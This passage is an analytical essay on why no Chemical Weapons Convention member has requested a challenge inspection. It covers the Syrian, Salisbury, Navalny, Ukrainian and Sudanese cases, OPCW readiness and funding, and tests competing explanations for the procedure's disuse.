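An American judge would therefore apply a stricter test than the Executive Council. Evidence just good enough to keep the Council from stopping an inspection might not persuade a judge, particularly if the requesting state had withheld intelligence to protect its sources. Tucker notes that if a site had several owners and they all refused access, the government would need a separate warrant for each. Asada lists Britain, France, Canada and Australia among the other countries whose laws provide for a warrant when an owner refuses a challenge inspection.

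A second provision bars anyone from sending inspection samples to a laboratory outside the United States. In the workshop's scenario, inspectors have instructions to take duplicates of any suspicious or ambiguous samples back to headquarters for confirmation, and the experts thought that a sample suspected of containing an entirely new agent would have to go to an outside laboratory. For an inspection in the United States, that laboratory would have to be American. Other governments might doubt a negative result if the country under suspicion had hosted all the analysis.

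The broadest limit is section 307, which allows the president to refuse a request to inspect any facility in the United States, public or private, if he decides that the inspection might threaten national security interests. The section does not require him to offer the inspectors another way to settle their doubts. It says the power should be used "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", but it leaves the president to judge what that means.

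The treaty already protects military secrets through managed access, so section 307 matters mainly when a president wants to keep inspectors out altogether. Asada adds that passing the act did not itself break the treaty, because only an actual refusal would. No president has had to decide whether to refuse a challenge inspection, because no state has requested one. The power to refuse was still in force in April 2026, with the same wording, according to the U.S. Code's *National security exception*.

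The Congressional Research Service explains that these provisions are meant to protect national security and commercial secrets. It also reports that the treaty's supporters believe that blocking a challenge inspection would violate a basic premise of the convention and that keeping the samples in the United States weakens confidence in the results. They also worried that other countries would use the American law as an excuse for similar restrictions. If the United States requested an inspection of Iran, Iranian officials could point out that an American president claims the right to refuse one.

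## 2013 to December 2026: chemical attacks and the procedures used instead

Until 2012, members argued mostly about stockpiles and laboratories they suspected one another of hiding. From 2013 they also had to respond to chemical attacks, first in Syria and later in England, Russia and Ukraine. No member requested a challenge inspection. The table lists the procedures they chose instead.

| Case | Procedure | Who had to agree | Where inspectors could go | What it could establish |
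|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria's stockpile, from 2013 | Special disarmament plan | Executive Council and UN Security Council | Declared sites, and others that a member named | Whether Syria had declared everything |
| Attacks in Syria, from 2014 | Fact-Finding Mission | Director-General and Syria | Places that Syria and the fighting left open | Whether someone used a chemical weapon |
| Attacks in Syria, 2015 to 2017 | Joint UN-OPCW investigation | UN Security Council | Places that Syria and the fighting left open | Who was responsible |
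| Attacks in Syria, from 2018 | OPCW attribution team | Conference of the States Parties | Places that Syria left open | Who was responsible |
| Salisbury, Navalny and Ukraine | Technical assistance | The state asking for help | That state's own territory | Which chemical was in the samples |
| Navalny and Sudan | Clarification request | Only the states asking | Nowhere | What the accused state is willing to say |

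### Syria joins under threat

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria then agreed to give up its chemical weapons under a plan American and Russian diplomats had worked out, and it acceded to the treaty on 14 September. On 27 September, more than two weeks before the treaty took effect for Syria, the Executive Council adopted special rules for the country, and the UN Security Council backed them the same day in resolution 2118.

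Those rules included something close to a challenge inspection, for Syria only. Inspectors were to visit the sites that Syria declared and any other site that a member state identified as part of the programme, unless the Director-General considered the visit unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. The Director-General could therefore turn down a request alone, whereas stopping one under Article IX required 31 governments to act together.

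The plan worked well for what Syria declared. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production plants, and other countries destroyed the chemicals that left Syria in 2014. But OPCW staff recorded 26 problems with the declaration, and after years of questioning Syrian officials, they had resolved only seven by May 2026. The rest concern large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared.

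### Who carried out the attacks?

Assad's forces went on using chemical weapons, and investigators needed new authority to find out who was responsible. The Fact-Finding Mission, which the Director-General set up in 2014, could establish only whether an attack had involved a chemical weapon. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify the attackers. Its investigators blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate that November.

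Governments that wanted investigators to keep identifying those behind chemical attacks in Syria turned to the OPCW's Conference, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018, the Conference voted 82 to 24 to create a team for this purpose. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so 71 of the 106 votes would have been enough. Two months before the vote, the United States, Britain and France had responded to the Douma attack with air strikes instead of requesting a challenge inspection.

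The team asks whether there are "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone carried out an attack, a lower standard than a criminal court applies. It presented its first report on 8 April 2020 (United Nations, 2020) and blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. On 9 July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons for those attacks, declare whatever it still had, and settle the open questions about its declaration.

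The Council adopted this decision by 29 votes to three, with nine abstentions. It needed 28 votes, so it would have failed if two supporters had abstained, even with only three governments voting against it. If a state had requested a challenge inspection and the Council had split the same way, the three opponents would have been 28 votes short of the 31 needed to stop it.

When the 90 days ended, Syria had done none of what the Council had asked. The decision also ordered inspections, but in May 2026, almost six years later, the OPCW was still waiting until it was safe enough to send a team.

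### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Assad lost power in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors to look further. Besides the 26 sites Syria had declared, the OPCW has information about more than 100 others that may have played a part in the programme. Between March 2025 and May 2026, its teams visited more than 20 sites and took 19 samples. Laboratories found two chemical warfare agents in rotting, buried barrels. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that samples from another site contained signs of nerve agents.

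In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several sites near Syria's northern coast and in the centre of the country. They also found thousands of pages of documents there. On 15 June Syria amended its declaration to add facilities, materials, munitions and storage sites, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights.

Inspectors learned more in those 15 months than they had from the Council's demands in the previous decade. They could now interview the programme's experts and read its files. Before 2024, a challenge inspection would have given them the right to enter the same hiding places, but some government would first have had to know which site to name, and it is not clear that any did.

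Even a cooperative government could not always preserve the evidence. In August 2025 former weapons experts told the OPCW that 75 undeclared cylinders, which might have counted as chemical weapons, were at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW and Syria postponed a visit because nobody could guarantee the inspectors' safety. When a team arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone, and Syrian officials said they did not know where. The next day the officials said the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly ended up at a scrapyard. Inspectors later saw parts there that may have come from the cylinders.

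The Syrian authorities opened an investigation, and the loss may have resulted from carelessness. Under the treaty's deadlines, a challenge inspection team would have had to reach the base within days rather than five months, but it would have faced the same danger.

Other members were keen to encourage the new government. When the Conference suspended Syria's rights in 2021, it required Syria to meet all the demands of July 2020 before regaining them. In November 2025 the Conference let the Council consider progress instead, and in July 2026 the Council restored the rights although 19 of the 26 problems remained open. Qatar had proposed the decision with 66 co-sponsors, according to Libnanews' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026).

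Russia rejected the new findings. Its representative accused the OPCW at a Security Council meeting of fabricating evidence and relying on "mock witnesses", according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. By then Syria's own government was confirming that its predecessor had hidden weapons, so Russia would probably have rejected an inspection's findings too.

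### Salisbury and Alexei Navalny

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. A British woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died from the same poison.

Britain asked the OPCW for technical assistance under Article VIII, which allows the staff to help a member on request without a Council vote. Experts travelled to England, took samples and confirmed the British identification of the chemical. They did not say where it came from. The procedure suited Britain because the victims and the contaminated places were on its own territory, but it gave nobody a right to enter a Russian laboratory.

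Germany used the same procedure in 2020. Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell ill on a flight in Siberia that August and was later treated in Berlin. OPCW experts took blood and urine samples there, and laboratories found a nerve agent that was similar to the Novichoks on the treaty's schedules but was not listed. In a challenge inspection, a host that restricted the tests to scheduled chemicals could have prevented the inspectors from identifying it.

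The poisoning had taken place in Russia, so the accusers also needed answers from the Russian government. On 5 October 2021 Britain, acting for 45 members, sent Russia questions under Article IX about what Russia had done to investigate the poisoning. Russia replied two days later, within the ten-day limit, and sent its own questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The governments that had asked thought the reply did not answer their questions.

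The treaty offered them further steps, including a challenge inspection, but they did not request one. The Open Nuclear Network (2024), a research group that studied such cases for lessons about the nuclear test ban, concluded that a formal clarification request creates "a very public stage" that governments could misuse. In this case Russia replied within the time limit set by Article IX but used its reply to make counter-accusations, and the article has no means of ensuring that an answer is useful.

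Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. On 14 February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a poison that occurs naturally in a South American frog and that chemists can also make. In response to their letter, the OPCW's Director-General said on 2 March that the treaty covers any toxic chemical used to kill, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. He left it to the member states and the Council to decide what to do about the accusation.

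### Tear gas in Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the two countries have accused each other of using toxic chemicals. In May 2024 the OPCW called the information from both sides "insufficiently substantiated", according to The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*.

Ukraine then asked for technical assistance over an attack on a trench near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. The OPCW's experts collected documents and witness accounts, and Ukrainian officials gave them a grenade shell and two soil samples, according to Defence Blog's *OPCW confirms use of banned gas in Ukraine*. Two laboratories found CS, a tear gas that the treaty bans in warfare. This is strong evidence of what the samples contained, but the experts relied partly on Ukraine to establish where they came from. By March 2026 the experts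 had visited the country three times and confirmed CS in several instances, but had not identified who was responsible.

In July 2025 Ukraine asked the OPCW for an investigation that could identify those responsible. In March 2026 the Director-General told the Council that his staff had no authority to conduct one. When the Conference created the attribution team in 2018, it gave the team a mandate only for Syria. For other countries, it endorsed attribution as a principle and let the staff offer expertise to a state investigating an attack on its own territory. An independent OPCW investigation into responsibility in Ukraine would need a new decision by the members.

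Ukraine therefore investigated the Illinka attack itself, with OPCW experts advising. In a report that members received in November 2026, Ukraine concluded that Russian forces had dropped the grenade from a drone. Investigators had found a video of the attack on a pro-Russian Telegram channel (Quell 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*). They also traced that type of grenade from a Russian state factory to an arsenal and then to units at the front (UNN, *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*). Ukraine counts more than 14,000 similar attacks in the war.

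The OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's procedures met its standards, but the conclusion about Russia is Ukraine's own. Russia can easily reply that one side in a war has investigated the other. On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. If they took this to the Executive Council, they would need 28 votes, so an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against.

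As the victim of an attack, Ukraine could also have demanded an investigation of alleged use under Article X. This required no prior vote, and the inspectors would have worked under the treaty's own mandate instead of assisting a Ukrainian inquiry.

On 7 July 2025, Russia also requested an assistance visit, to examine its accusations against Ukraine. The staff were still discussing legal and technical questions with Russian diplomats in March 2026, and by November Moscow expected the visit in 2027, according to *Следствие везли* (Fenin, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*. Technical assistance has no deadlines like those for a challenge inspection, so a visit can be delayed for as long as the two sides disagree about its terms.

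### Sudan and the demand for access

The accusations against Sudan are closer to what the negotiators designed challenge inspections for, because they concern hidden production and storage as well as attacks. Sudan's army has been fighting a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023. In April 2025 the American government determined that Sudan had used chemical weapons in 2024, and it later imposed two rounds of sanctions. Sudan denies the charge and has set up a national committee to investigate.

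At the Executive Council in July 2026, the American delegation rejected that committee as a substitute for international verification. It called on Sudan to declare any chemical weapons and give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). This demand went further in one respect than a challenge inspection, which would have left Sudan the protection of managed access, but it was made in a speech, which Sudan could ignore more easily than a formal request.

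Later that month Sudan said that it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW and that it had never meant its committee to replace the treaty's procedures, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026).

More evidence appeared in September, when *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* published accounts of an apparent Sudanese programme to make and test chlorine bombs. According to allAfrica's *Sudan's Military Is Accused of Using Chlorine Bombs*, their material came from an unnamed Middle Eastern intelligence agency. This is a reason for caution, because the agency may have its own interests in the war.

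Lennie Phillips, a former inspector who had worked for the OPCW in Syria, thought the material was consistent with a chemical weapons programme but insufficient to establish that anyone had used the weapons, according to The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan 'chlorine attack' inquiry* (2026). According to The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026), a separate group of former OPCW officials interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. They found credible evidence that people had been exposed to toxic chemicals, but could not identify the substances or determine that they came from weapons.

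Several governments have sent Sudan clarification requests under Article IX. In March 2026 the Director-General told the Council that nobody had sent the OPCW a sufficiently substantiated request to do more, and that its staff could not act on their own initiative. His successor, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference in November that she had offered Sudan technical help with its national investigation. She was disappointed not to have received more detailed information and asked governments with evidence to share it, confidentially if necessary. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain again called on Sudan to complete its investigation and share the findings in full.

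These efforts keep running into difficulty because the OPCW wants detailed evidence before it does more, but *The Washington Post* noted that proving that a programme exists would take access to the sites, the witnesses and physical evidence. A challenge inspection could solve this problem, since a request does not require proof. The September reports described a place where people apparently filled gas cylinders, and a government that knew its location could name it in a request.

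Sudan held a seat on the Executive Council throughout 2026. On 24 November the Conference chose other African members for the term that begins in May 2027, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). If a state had requested a challenge inspection of Sudan, the seat would have helped Sudan only in the Council's review after the inspection, not in the vote on whether to stop it.

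### Visas, radios and aircraft

In July 2025 the OPCW's staff told the Council how ready they were for a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use (*Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025).

The OPCW had kept practising both procedures, although no state had yet requested either. Over the previous year, 16 people attended a workshop on them, and 13 inspectors rehearsed complicated cases in Slovakia with real chemical warfare agents. The OPCW keeps equipment ready for a short-notice departure, has a laboratory it can send with a team, and has created an Office of Special Missions to run such operations. Its inspectors have field experience from Syria, Britain, Germany and Ukraine, although every host except Assad's government wanted them there.

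The larger gaps are in the member states' preparations. Many have not settled certain practical matters that the treaty requires them to arrange in advance so that a team can arrive quickly.

| What a team may need | States with an arrangement, May 2025 | States without one, or with only part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year visas, or entry without a visa | 144 | 49 |
| Named airports or border crossings | 142 | 51 |
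| Clearance for chartered aircraft | 94 | 99 |
| Radio frequencies | 86 | 107 |

The first row includes states that have only promised the visas, and the third includes 28 states that have explained how to speed up a clearance but have not issued one. None of these gaps would entitle an accused government to refuse an inspection. But a government could use missing paperwork as an excuse to delay inspectors by a day, which may be long enough to remove evidence from the site by lorry.

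Aircraft also remained a problem, and in 2025 the staff were still asking members for agreements on short-notice flights. The agency was also losing experience, because most employees have to leave after seven years. Since November 2024 the Director-General has been able to rehire former inspectors, and the staff say this has led to a noticeable improvement.

### The money runs short

On 23 November 2026 Dallafior told the Conference that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget and had used up an €8 million reserve. She had written to her staff a few days earlier that operations would pause in December while the agency revised its 2027 plans. The pause was to include deployments to Syria and some work that governments support with voluntary contributions, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026).

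The United States owed most of the missing money. Gregory Koblentz, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, told Reuters that by October the United States had paid only a fifth of the €17 million it owed for 2026. That left about €13.6 million unpaid, or roughly two-thirds of the gap. The US government had demanded immediate inspections in Sudan in July, but its unpaid contribution was the main reason the agency could not easily pay for them. Koblentz expected the shortage to prevent new investigations in both Sudan and Ukraine.

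The Executive Council had unanimously supported a revised budget for 2027, with 241 inspections of the chemical industry, compared with 200 in 2025. But members may still not pay their share, and if the OPCW cannot fund the planned inspections, it will not have inspectors to reassign from them.

Nothing in Article IX allows the Director-General to turn down a complete request for a challenge inspection because money is short, and the pause in December does not change the treaty's deadlines. If a state requested an inspection now, the OPCW could probably get a team of about ten to a peaceful country with regular flights. It already employs the inspectors and owns the equipment, so the main extra costs would be travel, interpreters and laboratory work. A team of 30 for a large chemical complex would be much harder to send without a reserve.

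An inspection in Sudan would be harder still, whatever the size of the team. The OPCW withdrew its staff from Syria in March 2026 because of threats in the region, even though the Syrian government wanted them there. In Sudan, a country at war, inspectors would need the army they were investigating to protect them. A wealthy government could offer to pay for the inspection, as Britain and others have done for the work in Syria. But if the donor were also the accuser, Sudan would have an obvious argument for rejecting the result.

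## Why no state has asked: the explanations tested

The Australian adviser Robert Mathews writes in *The First Review Conference of the CWC* that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year in the treaty's early years. At that pace, governments would have filed about 20 by the 2003 conference. They had filed none by then, and still had not filed any by December 2026.

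Governments seldom explain why they did not act, so most of the explanations come from lawyers, former officials and arms control groups. None covers every case, and some fit chemical attacks, such as those in Salisbury and Ukraine, much better than suspicions about hidden weapons, such as those about Iran, Syria and Sudan. The ratings below are judgements about how well each explanation fits the record.

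| Explanation | Chemical attacks | Suspected hidden weapons |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence lies with the victims or at the attack site | Strong | Weak |
| A cheaper procedure can answer the question | Strong | Weak |
| The inspectors might find nothing | Moderate | Strong |
| The accused state would refuse or delay | Moderate | Moderate |
| A request would expose intelligence | Weak | Moderate |
| The accused state would retaliate | Moderate for the United States, weak for most others | Moderate for the United States, weak for most others |
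| A request carries a stigma | Weak | Weak |
| The Council would stop the request | Weak | Weak |

The table leaves out the claim that the threat of an inspection deters violations, because the absence of requests doesn't establish whether that claim is true.

### Would the Council have stopped a request?

Few people argue that states have not asked because they fear losing the vote. Greengarden, a law student, considers and rejects this explanation in a 2019 article, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. He counted 12 Council members that had condemned Syria's chemical attacks and supported the American-led air strikes of April 2018. If the United States had made the request, it could not have voted. But if the other 11 had simply abstained, at most 29 members could have voted against the inspection, two short of the 31 needed to stop it.

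The Council's July 2020 vote to set Syria a deadline for declaring its remaining weapons gives a rough measure of Syria's support. The decision received 29 votes. If starting an inspection required a two-thirds vote, it would need 28. Had the requesting state been one of the 29 and not voted, the loss of one more vote would have blocked the inspection. Under the Convention's rule, Syria's supporters would have needed 31 votes within 12 hours to stop an inspection. That is two more than the July decision received after members had had three months to read the investigators' report.

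The Council was therefore no real barrier to an inspection of Syria in 2020. The vote is weaker evidence about other cases. It followed the first formal accusation by the OPCW's staff against a member, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), so the case against Syria was unusually strong. Members were also voting on a list of demands, and some might have been less willing to support a search at short notice. Syria had few allies, and Russia, China or the United States could probably call on many more, although even they would struggle to find the 31 votes needed to block an inspection within 12 hours.

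A request could also embarrass the state that made it even if the Council failed to block the inspection. If 25 governments voted to stop it, the inspection would go ahead, but the accused state could say that most of the Council had rejected the request as frivolous or abusive.

### The air strikes of April 2018

Syria is the best test of the other explanations. Its government had used chemical weapons, and its accusers said they knew which sites were involved. They fired missiles at those sites without first requesting a challenge inspection.

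On 14 April 2018, a week after the attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. They aimed 76 of the missiles at the Barzah research centre outside Damascus. The other two sites were near Homs. Paul Walker of Green Cross International, an environmental group, asked why the United States had not requested a challenge inspection if it had such specific intelligence. Greengarden argues that it should have.

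His case is most detailed for Barzah. In November 2016 the Executive Council ordered inspections there twice a year, and the last two before the strikes found no scheduled chemicals and no activity that broke the treaty. But Syria had five weeks to prepare for the first visit. The OPCW announced on 19 January 2017 that inspectors would come on 29 January. Syria postponed the visit for security reasons and did not let them in until 25 February, and even then they did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have cut the warning to about five days.

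Greengarden was too hopeful in also expecting an American observer to watch the inspectors at work and traffic checks to prevent Assad from moving weapons unseen. Syria could have turned the observer away, and it would have had up to two days between learning the location and the inspectors' arrival there.

Time was a bigger problem. If the United States had filed a request on the morning after the attack and the inspectors had landed 36 hours later, the treaty's deadlines would have let Syria keep them out of the buildings until 14 April, the day of the strikes. The inspectors could then have spent 84 hours on site and would have needed more time to report. Governments that wanted to respond within a week could not have waited for the result.

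The allies also wanted to punish Syria for Douma, and an inspection could at most have established what was in a building. The Pentagon called the strikes a "justified, legitimate and proportionate response" to Syria's use of chemical weapons. A request would also have revealed to Assad which buildings the allies were watching, and it might have put inspectors inside a future target.

Greengarden replies that the strikes achieved little. In 2017 the United States fired 59 missiles at Syria's Shayrat air base, and aircraft were taking off from it again within hours. After the strikes of 2018, American officials said Syria kept a large quantity of chemical weapons elsewhere, and they believed some were in schools and blocks of flats. This supports his view that bombing was a poor way to disarm Syria. But it weakens the case for inspecting Barzah, because inspectors there could not have found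 weapons stored elsewhere.

The allies could also get inspectors into Syria without Article IX, because the special rules of 2013 let any member name a suspect site there. A government still needed a reliable location and some reason to think that Syria would let the inspectors see it.

An inspection could not have replaced the strikes that week. The case for one is stronger in the years before and after, when no government had to act within days. Greengarden wrote in 2019 that it was not too late, since the fighting had eased and many chemical agents leave traces for years. Jean Pascal Zanders, a chemical weapons specialist, told him that governments did not want to "rock the boat". Inspectors found bombs and rockets in 2026, which confirmed that Syria had kept hiding weapons but did not show that anyone could have named the right building in 2019.

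### Refusal and delay

Greengarden thought that Syria might well break the treaty by refusing to open any site, and that this would damage the procedure for the future. Syria's later behaviour supports him. The Council ordered inspections at two sites in July 2020, and seven months later Syria had still not let inspectors in, according to *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*, a paper for the Arms Control Association (Masterson, 2021).

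A refusal could still help the accuser, however. Every member would receive a report that the accused state had kept inspectors out, and that state would have to explain why. If Syria had turned away a challenge inspection before April 2018, the United States would have found it easier to defend its strikes that month. The prospect of refusal might deter a government that wants to protect the procedure's reputation, but it is less likely to deter one that mainly wants to expose a violator.

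Delay is worse for the accuser than refusal because it is harder to condemn. Syria said it postponed the Barzah visit for security reasons, which could have been true during a civil war. If inspectors arrive late and find an empty building, they cannot tell whether the host cleared it in the meantime.

### The cost of a clean report

A government that requests an inspection also risks a report that finds no violation, which is the first explanation Asada lists. Failing to find a weapon does not prove that there is none, but he expects the public to think it does. The accused state could then claim that the OPCW had cleared it. He adds that the United States would find it harder to justify acting alone against a country after inspectors had found no clear evidence there.

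The accuser may learn little from such a report. Suppose a government is 70% sure that its neighbour has a secret weapons plant, and that inspectors have a 30% chance of detecting a plant if there is one and never report one by mistake. In 100 such cases, 70 neighbours would have a plant, and the inspectors would catch 21 of them and miss 49. They would also find nothing in the 30 innocent countries, so 49 of the 79 clean reports would be for guilty countries. A clean report should therefore lower the government's confidence only from 70% to about 62%.

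The government would therefore still think its neighbour was probably guilty, but it would now have to argue against an official report. It would also have had only a 21% chance of proving its case. The next table repeats the calculation for more effective inspections.

| Chance of detecting a real violation | Chance of a clean report | Confidence in a violation after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
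| 30% | 79% | 62% |
| 60% | 58% | 48% |
| 90% | 37% | 19% |

If inspectors had a 90% chance of detecting a violation, a clean report would be a good reason to drop the accusation. A clean report does serious harm only when inspectors are likely to miss a violation, and several specialists believe they are. Tucker, who supported using the procedure, wrote in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?* (2001) that an inspection had a low probability of finding a "smoking gun". Neither he nor Asada gives a figure, so the 30% used here is only an assumption.

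Greengarden answers that a state can request another inspection, since the treaty sets no limit. In the example, a second clean report would lower the government's confidence to about 53% if the second inspection was as likely to succeed as the first. But the host would have learned from the first visit where inspectors look. The other members would also be less patient with a second request and could more easily call it abusive.

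Something similar happened at Barzah without a challenge inspection. Greengarden used the two clean reports to question why the allies had bombed the site, although he also thought Syria might have hidden evidence before the inspectors came. The reports did not prevent the strikes, so a clean result does not necessarily stop a government from acting, but it does give critics an argument they would not otherwise have.

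This explanation fits accusers that have already committed themselves to a claim. In the early 2000s American intelligence officials told Congress that Iran had several thousand tonnes of chemical agents. If inspectors had gone to the wrong building and found nothing, Iran could have used their report to dispute the whole claim. A clean report on Sudan would make it harder for the United States to defend its sanctions. A government that was unsure would have less to lose, because it might welcome evidence that its neighbour was innocent.

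### Intelligence sources

Tucker and Asada both suggest that the United States did not want to reveal how it knew about Iran's alleged weapons. A state can make a vague accusation in a speech, but to request an inspection it has to identify a site and explain its suspicion. Even if the request names no source, the accused state might learn from it which building a satellite had photographed or which official had talked.

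This is a plausible reason why the United States has not requested a challenge inspection in Iran. It explains Syria in 2018 less well, because the missile strikes publicly revealed the three sites the allies suspected. The allies wanted surprise before the strikes, but they clearly did not need to keep the locations secret permanently.

Greengarden argues that Syria's accusers did not need secret evidence, since people had posted thousands of videos of the attacks. The videos could have helped keep the Council from voting to block a request. But they mostly showed where chemicals had hurt people, not where the government kept its weapons, and inspectors would still have needed to know where to go.

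In Sudan's case, a government could have cited the newspaper reports of September 2026 without revealing any intelligence of its own. It may not have known where the suspected filling site was, or it may have known but been afraid to say so because it was protecting a source. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, so they may attribute a government's silence to secrecy when it did not know the location.

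### Retaliation in kind

A state that receives an inspection may demand one in return. Asada thinks this would worry the United States in particular, because a president who used his power under American law to refuse an inspection would break the treaty. In 2001 Tucker advised the US government to prepare for a retaliatory inspection and suggested that President George W. Bush promise not to use that power. He reported that India and Russia had already taken steps towards similar exemptions.

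Greengarden also suggests that several governments make the request together, so that no single one becomes the target, and he expects the Council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous or abusive. That expectation contradicts his earlier point that 31 votes are almost impossible to collect against an American request. They would also be very hard to collect against a Syrian one, because about ten friendly or undecided governments could prevent the Council from blocking it.

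Russia's counter-questions about Alexei Navalny in 2021 were a mild form of retaliation, but replying to a letter is much less of a burden than admitting an inspection team. Fear of retaliation also cannot explain why none of nearly 200 governments has requested a challenge inspection. Most have no large military programme to protect, and Britain, which does, said in 1990 that it could open any site.

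### Stigma and the problem of going first

Some members hold that a challenge inspection should be a last resort, so a request could look like a hostile act. Tucker warned in 2001 that the longer the procedure went unused, the more politically charged it would become and the more proof other governments would expect. In *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Bertha (2021) expected the first inspection to draw massive political and media attention, and thought it would be hard to keep expectations reasonable if the inspectors could not reach a clear conclusion.

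The first state to request a challenge inspection would suffer most of the political damage, while all the others would benefit if later requests became more normal. Every government therefore has a reason to let another go first.

A European agreement shows that regular use can remove some of the stigma. Under the Stockholm Document of 1986, which aimed to make military activities more open, a state could request an inspection if it doubted another's compliance and gave its reasons. Governments made such requests routinely, which is probably why a new version of the rules dropped both conditions in 1994, according to Asada. He adds that the OPCW could not easily copy this change, because its members would have to amend a binding treaty and have no habit of requesting inspections.

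Stigma cannot be the main reason in the gravest cases. The United States accused Iran in front of the whole membership, bombed Syria and imposed sanctions on Sudan, all of which were at least as hostile as requesting an inspection. The same objection applies to another of Asada's suggestions, that Washington was thinking of its wider relations with the accused state, because its relations with Iran and Syria were already so bad that a request could have done little further damage. Politeness better explains why governments didn't request inspections over the many smaller doubts they never made public.

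### Cheaper procedures and evidence from victims

Many of the OPCW's early compliance problems did not call for inspectors, so states had little reason to request a challenge inspection over them. At the end of 1999, almost a third of members' initial declarations were still missing, often because governments lacked staff, laws or technical knowledge. Trapp writes that the agency treated such failures as "implementation deficiencies" and avoided the term "non-compliance" so as not to create hostility. Its staff visited governments to encourage them and, where possible, collected the declarations on the spot.

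The treaty does not rank violations by seriousness. As Trapp explains, it leaves each government to weigh the political consequences of a formal procedure against those of a private conversation. Mathews reports that a number of members used clarification to settle their concerns. They probably did so in private talks, since the Council had received no formal requests by 2003.

Attacks pose a different problem, because the best evidence is often far from any factory. The Salisbury samples were in England. Inspectors in a Russian laboratory might have found nothing, since an assassin needs only a tiny amount of nerve agent, which someone could carry out in a pocket. In 2017 assassins in Kuala Lumpur used the nerve agent VX to kill Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. North Korea was the obvious suspect but had never joined the treaty, so no member could demand an inspection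 there.

A factory inspection is even less useful when the weapon is chlorine. *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons*, from EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning, points out that a government can give up its sarin and mustard gas and continue chemical warfare with ordinary industrial chemicals. Inspectors who found chlorine cylinders at a Syrian plant would need further evidence to prove a violation, such as bomb parts or records linking the cylinders to an attack.

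These points explain well why Britain, Germany and Ukraine asked for technical assistance first, but not why governments went no further when the less demanding procedures failed. Russia's reply about Navalny settled nothing, and Syria spent years giving incomplete answers about its stockpile. An investigation of an attack would not have supplied the missing information. Greengarden notes that its inspectors may visit only areas that the attack could have affected. They would reach a weapons store only if it was nearby.

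### Does the threat work without being used?

Developed countries, including members of the European Union, have argued that the main purpose of challenge inspections is deterrence. A government might decide against building a secret weapons plant because any other member of the convention could send inspectors to it. If this worked perfectly, no state would cheat or need to ask for an inspection, so zero requests would be a sign of success.

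But there would also be no requests if governments had given up on the procedure. Violators would then cheat without fear of it, and their accusers would turn to speeches, sanctions or air strikes. The lack of requests therefore cannot show whether the procedure deters cheating or has been abandoned. The number of violations is more useful evidence, and that record is poor, because Syria hid weapons for years after it joined the treaty. Masterson suggests that the lack of any earlier challenge inspection may have led Assad's government to think it could hide them without much risk. That is only a guess about the government's reasoning, and one failure does not show that the threat has deterred nobody else.

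Asada gives two conditions for deterrence: an inspection must be a real possibility at any time, and it must have a real chance of detecting a violation. The voting rule helps with only part of the first, because a state must still request an inspection. Suppose a government planning a secret plant thinks there is a 5% chance that another state will request an inspection, a 95% chance that the Council will let it go ahead and a 30% chance that the inspectors will find the plant. These invented figures give a risk of exposure of about 1.4%. Removing the Council's vote would raise the risk only to 1.5%. Keeping the vote but raising the chance of a request to 50% would raise it to about 14%.

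Members have tried to keep the threat credible in other ways. The 2008 review conference again instructed the staff to stay ready for an inspection (OPCW 2022). Masterson wanted the agency to hold a large simulated inspection every year, and gave a 2011 exercise at a chemical plant in Bangkok as the most recent. Such exercises may convince a violator that inspectors could come, but they cannot convince it that any government will request an inspection.

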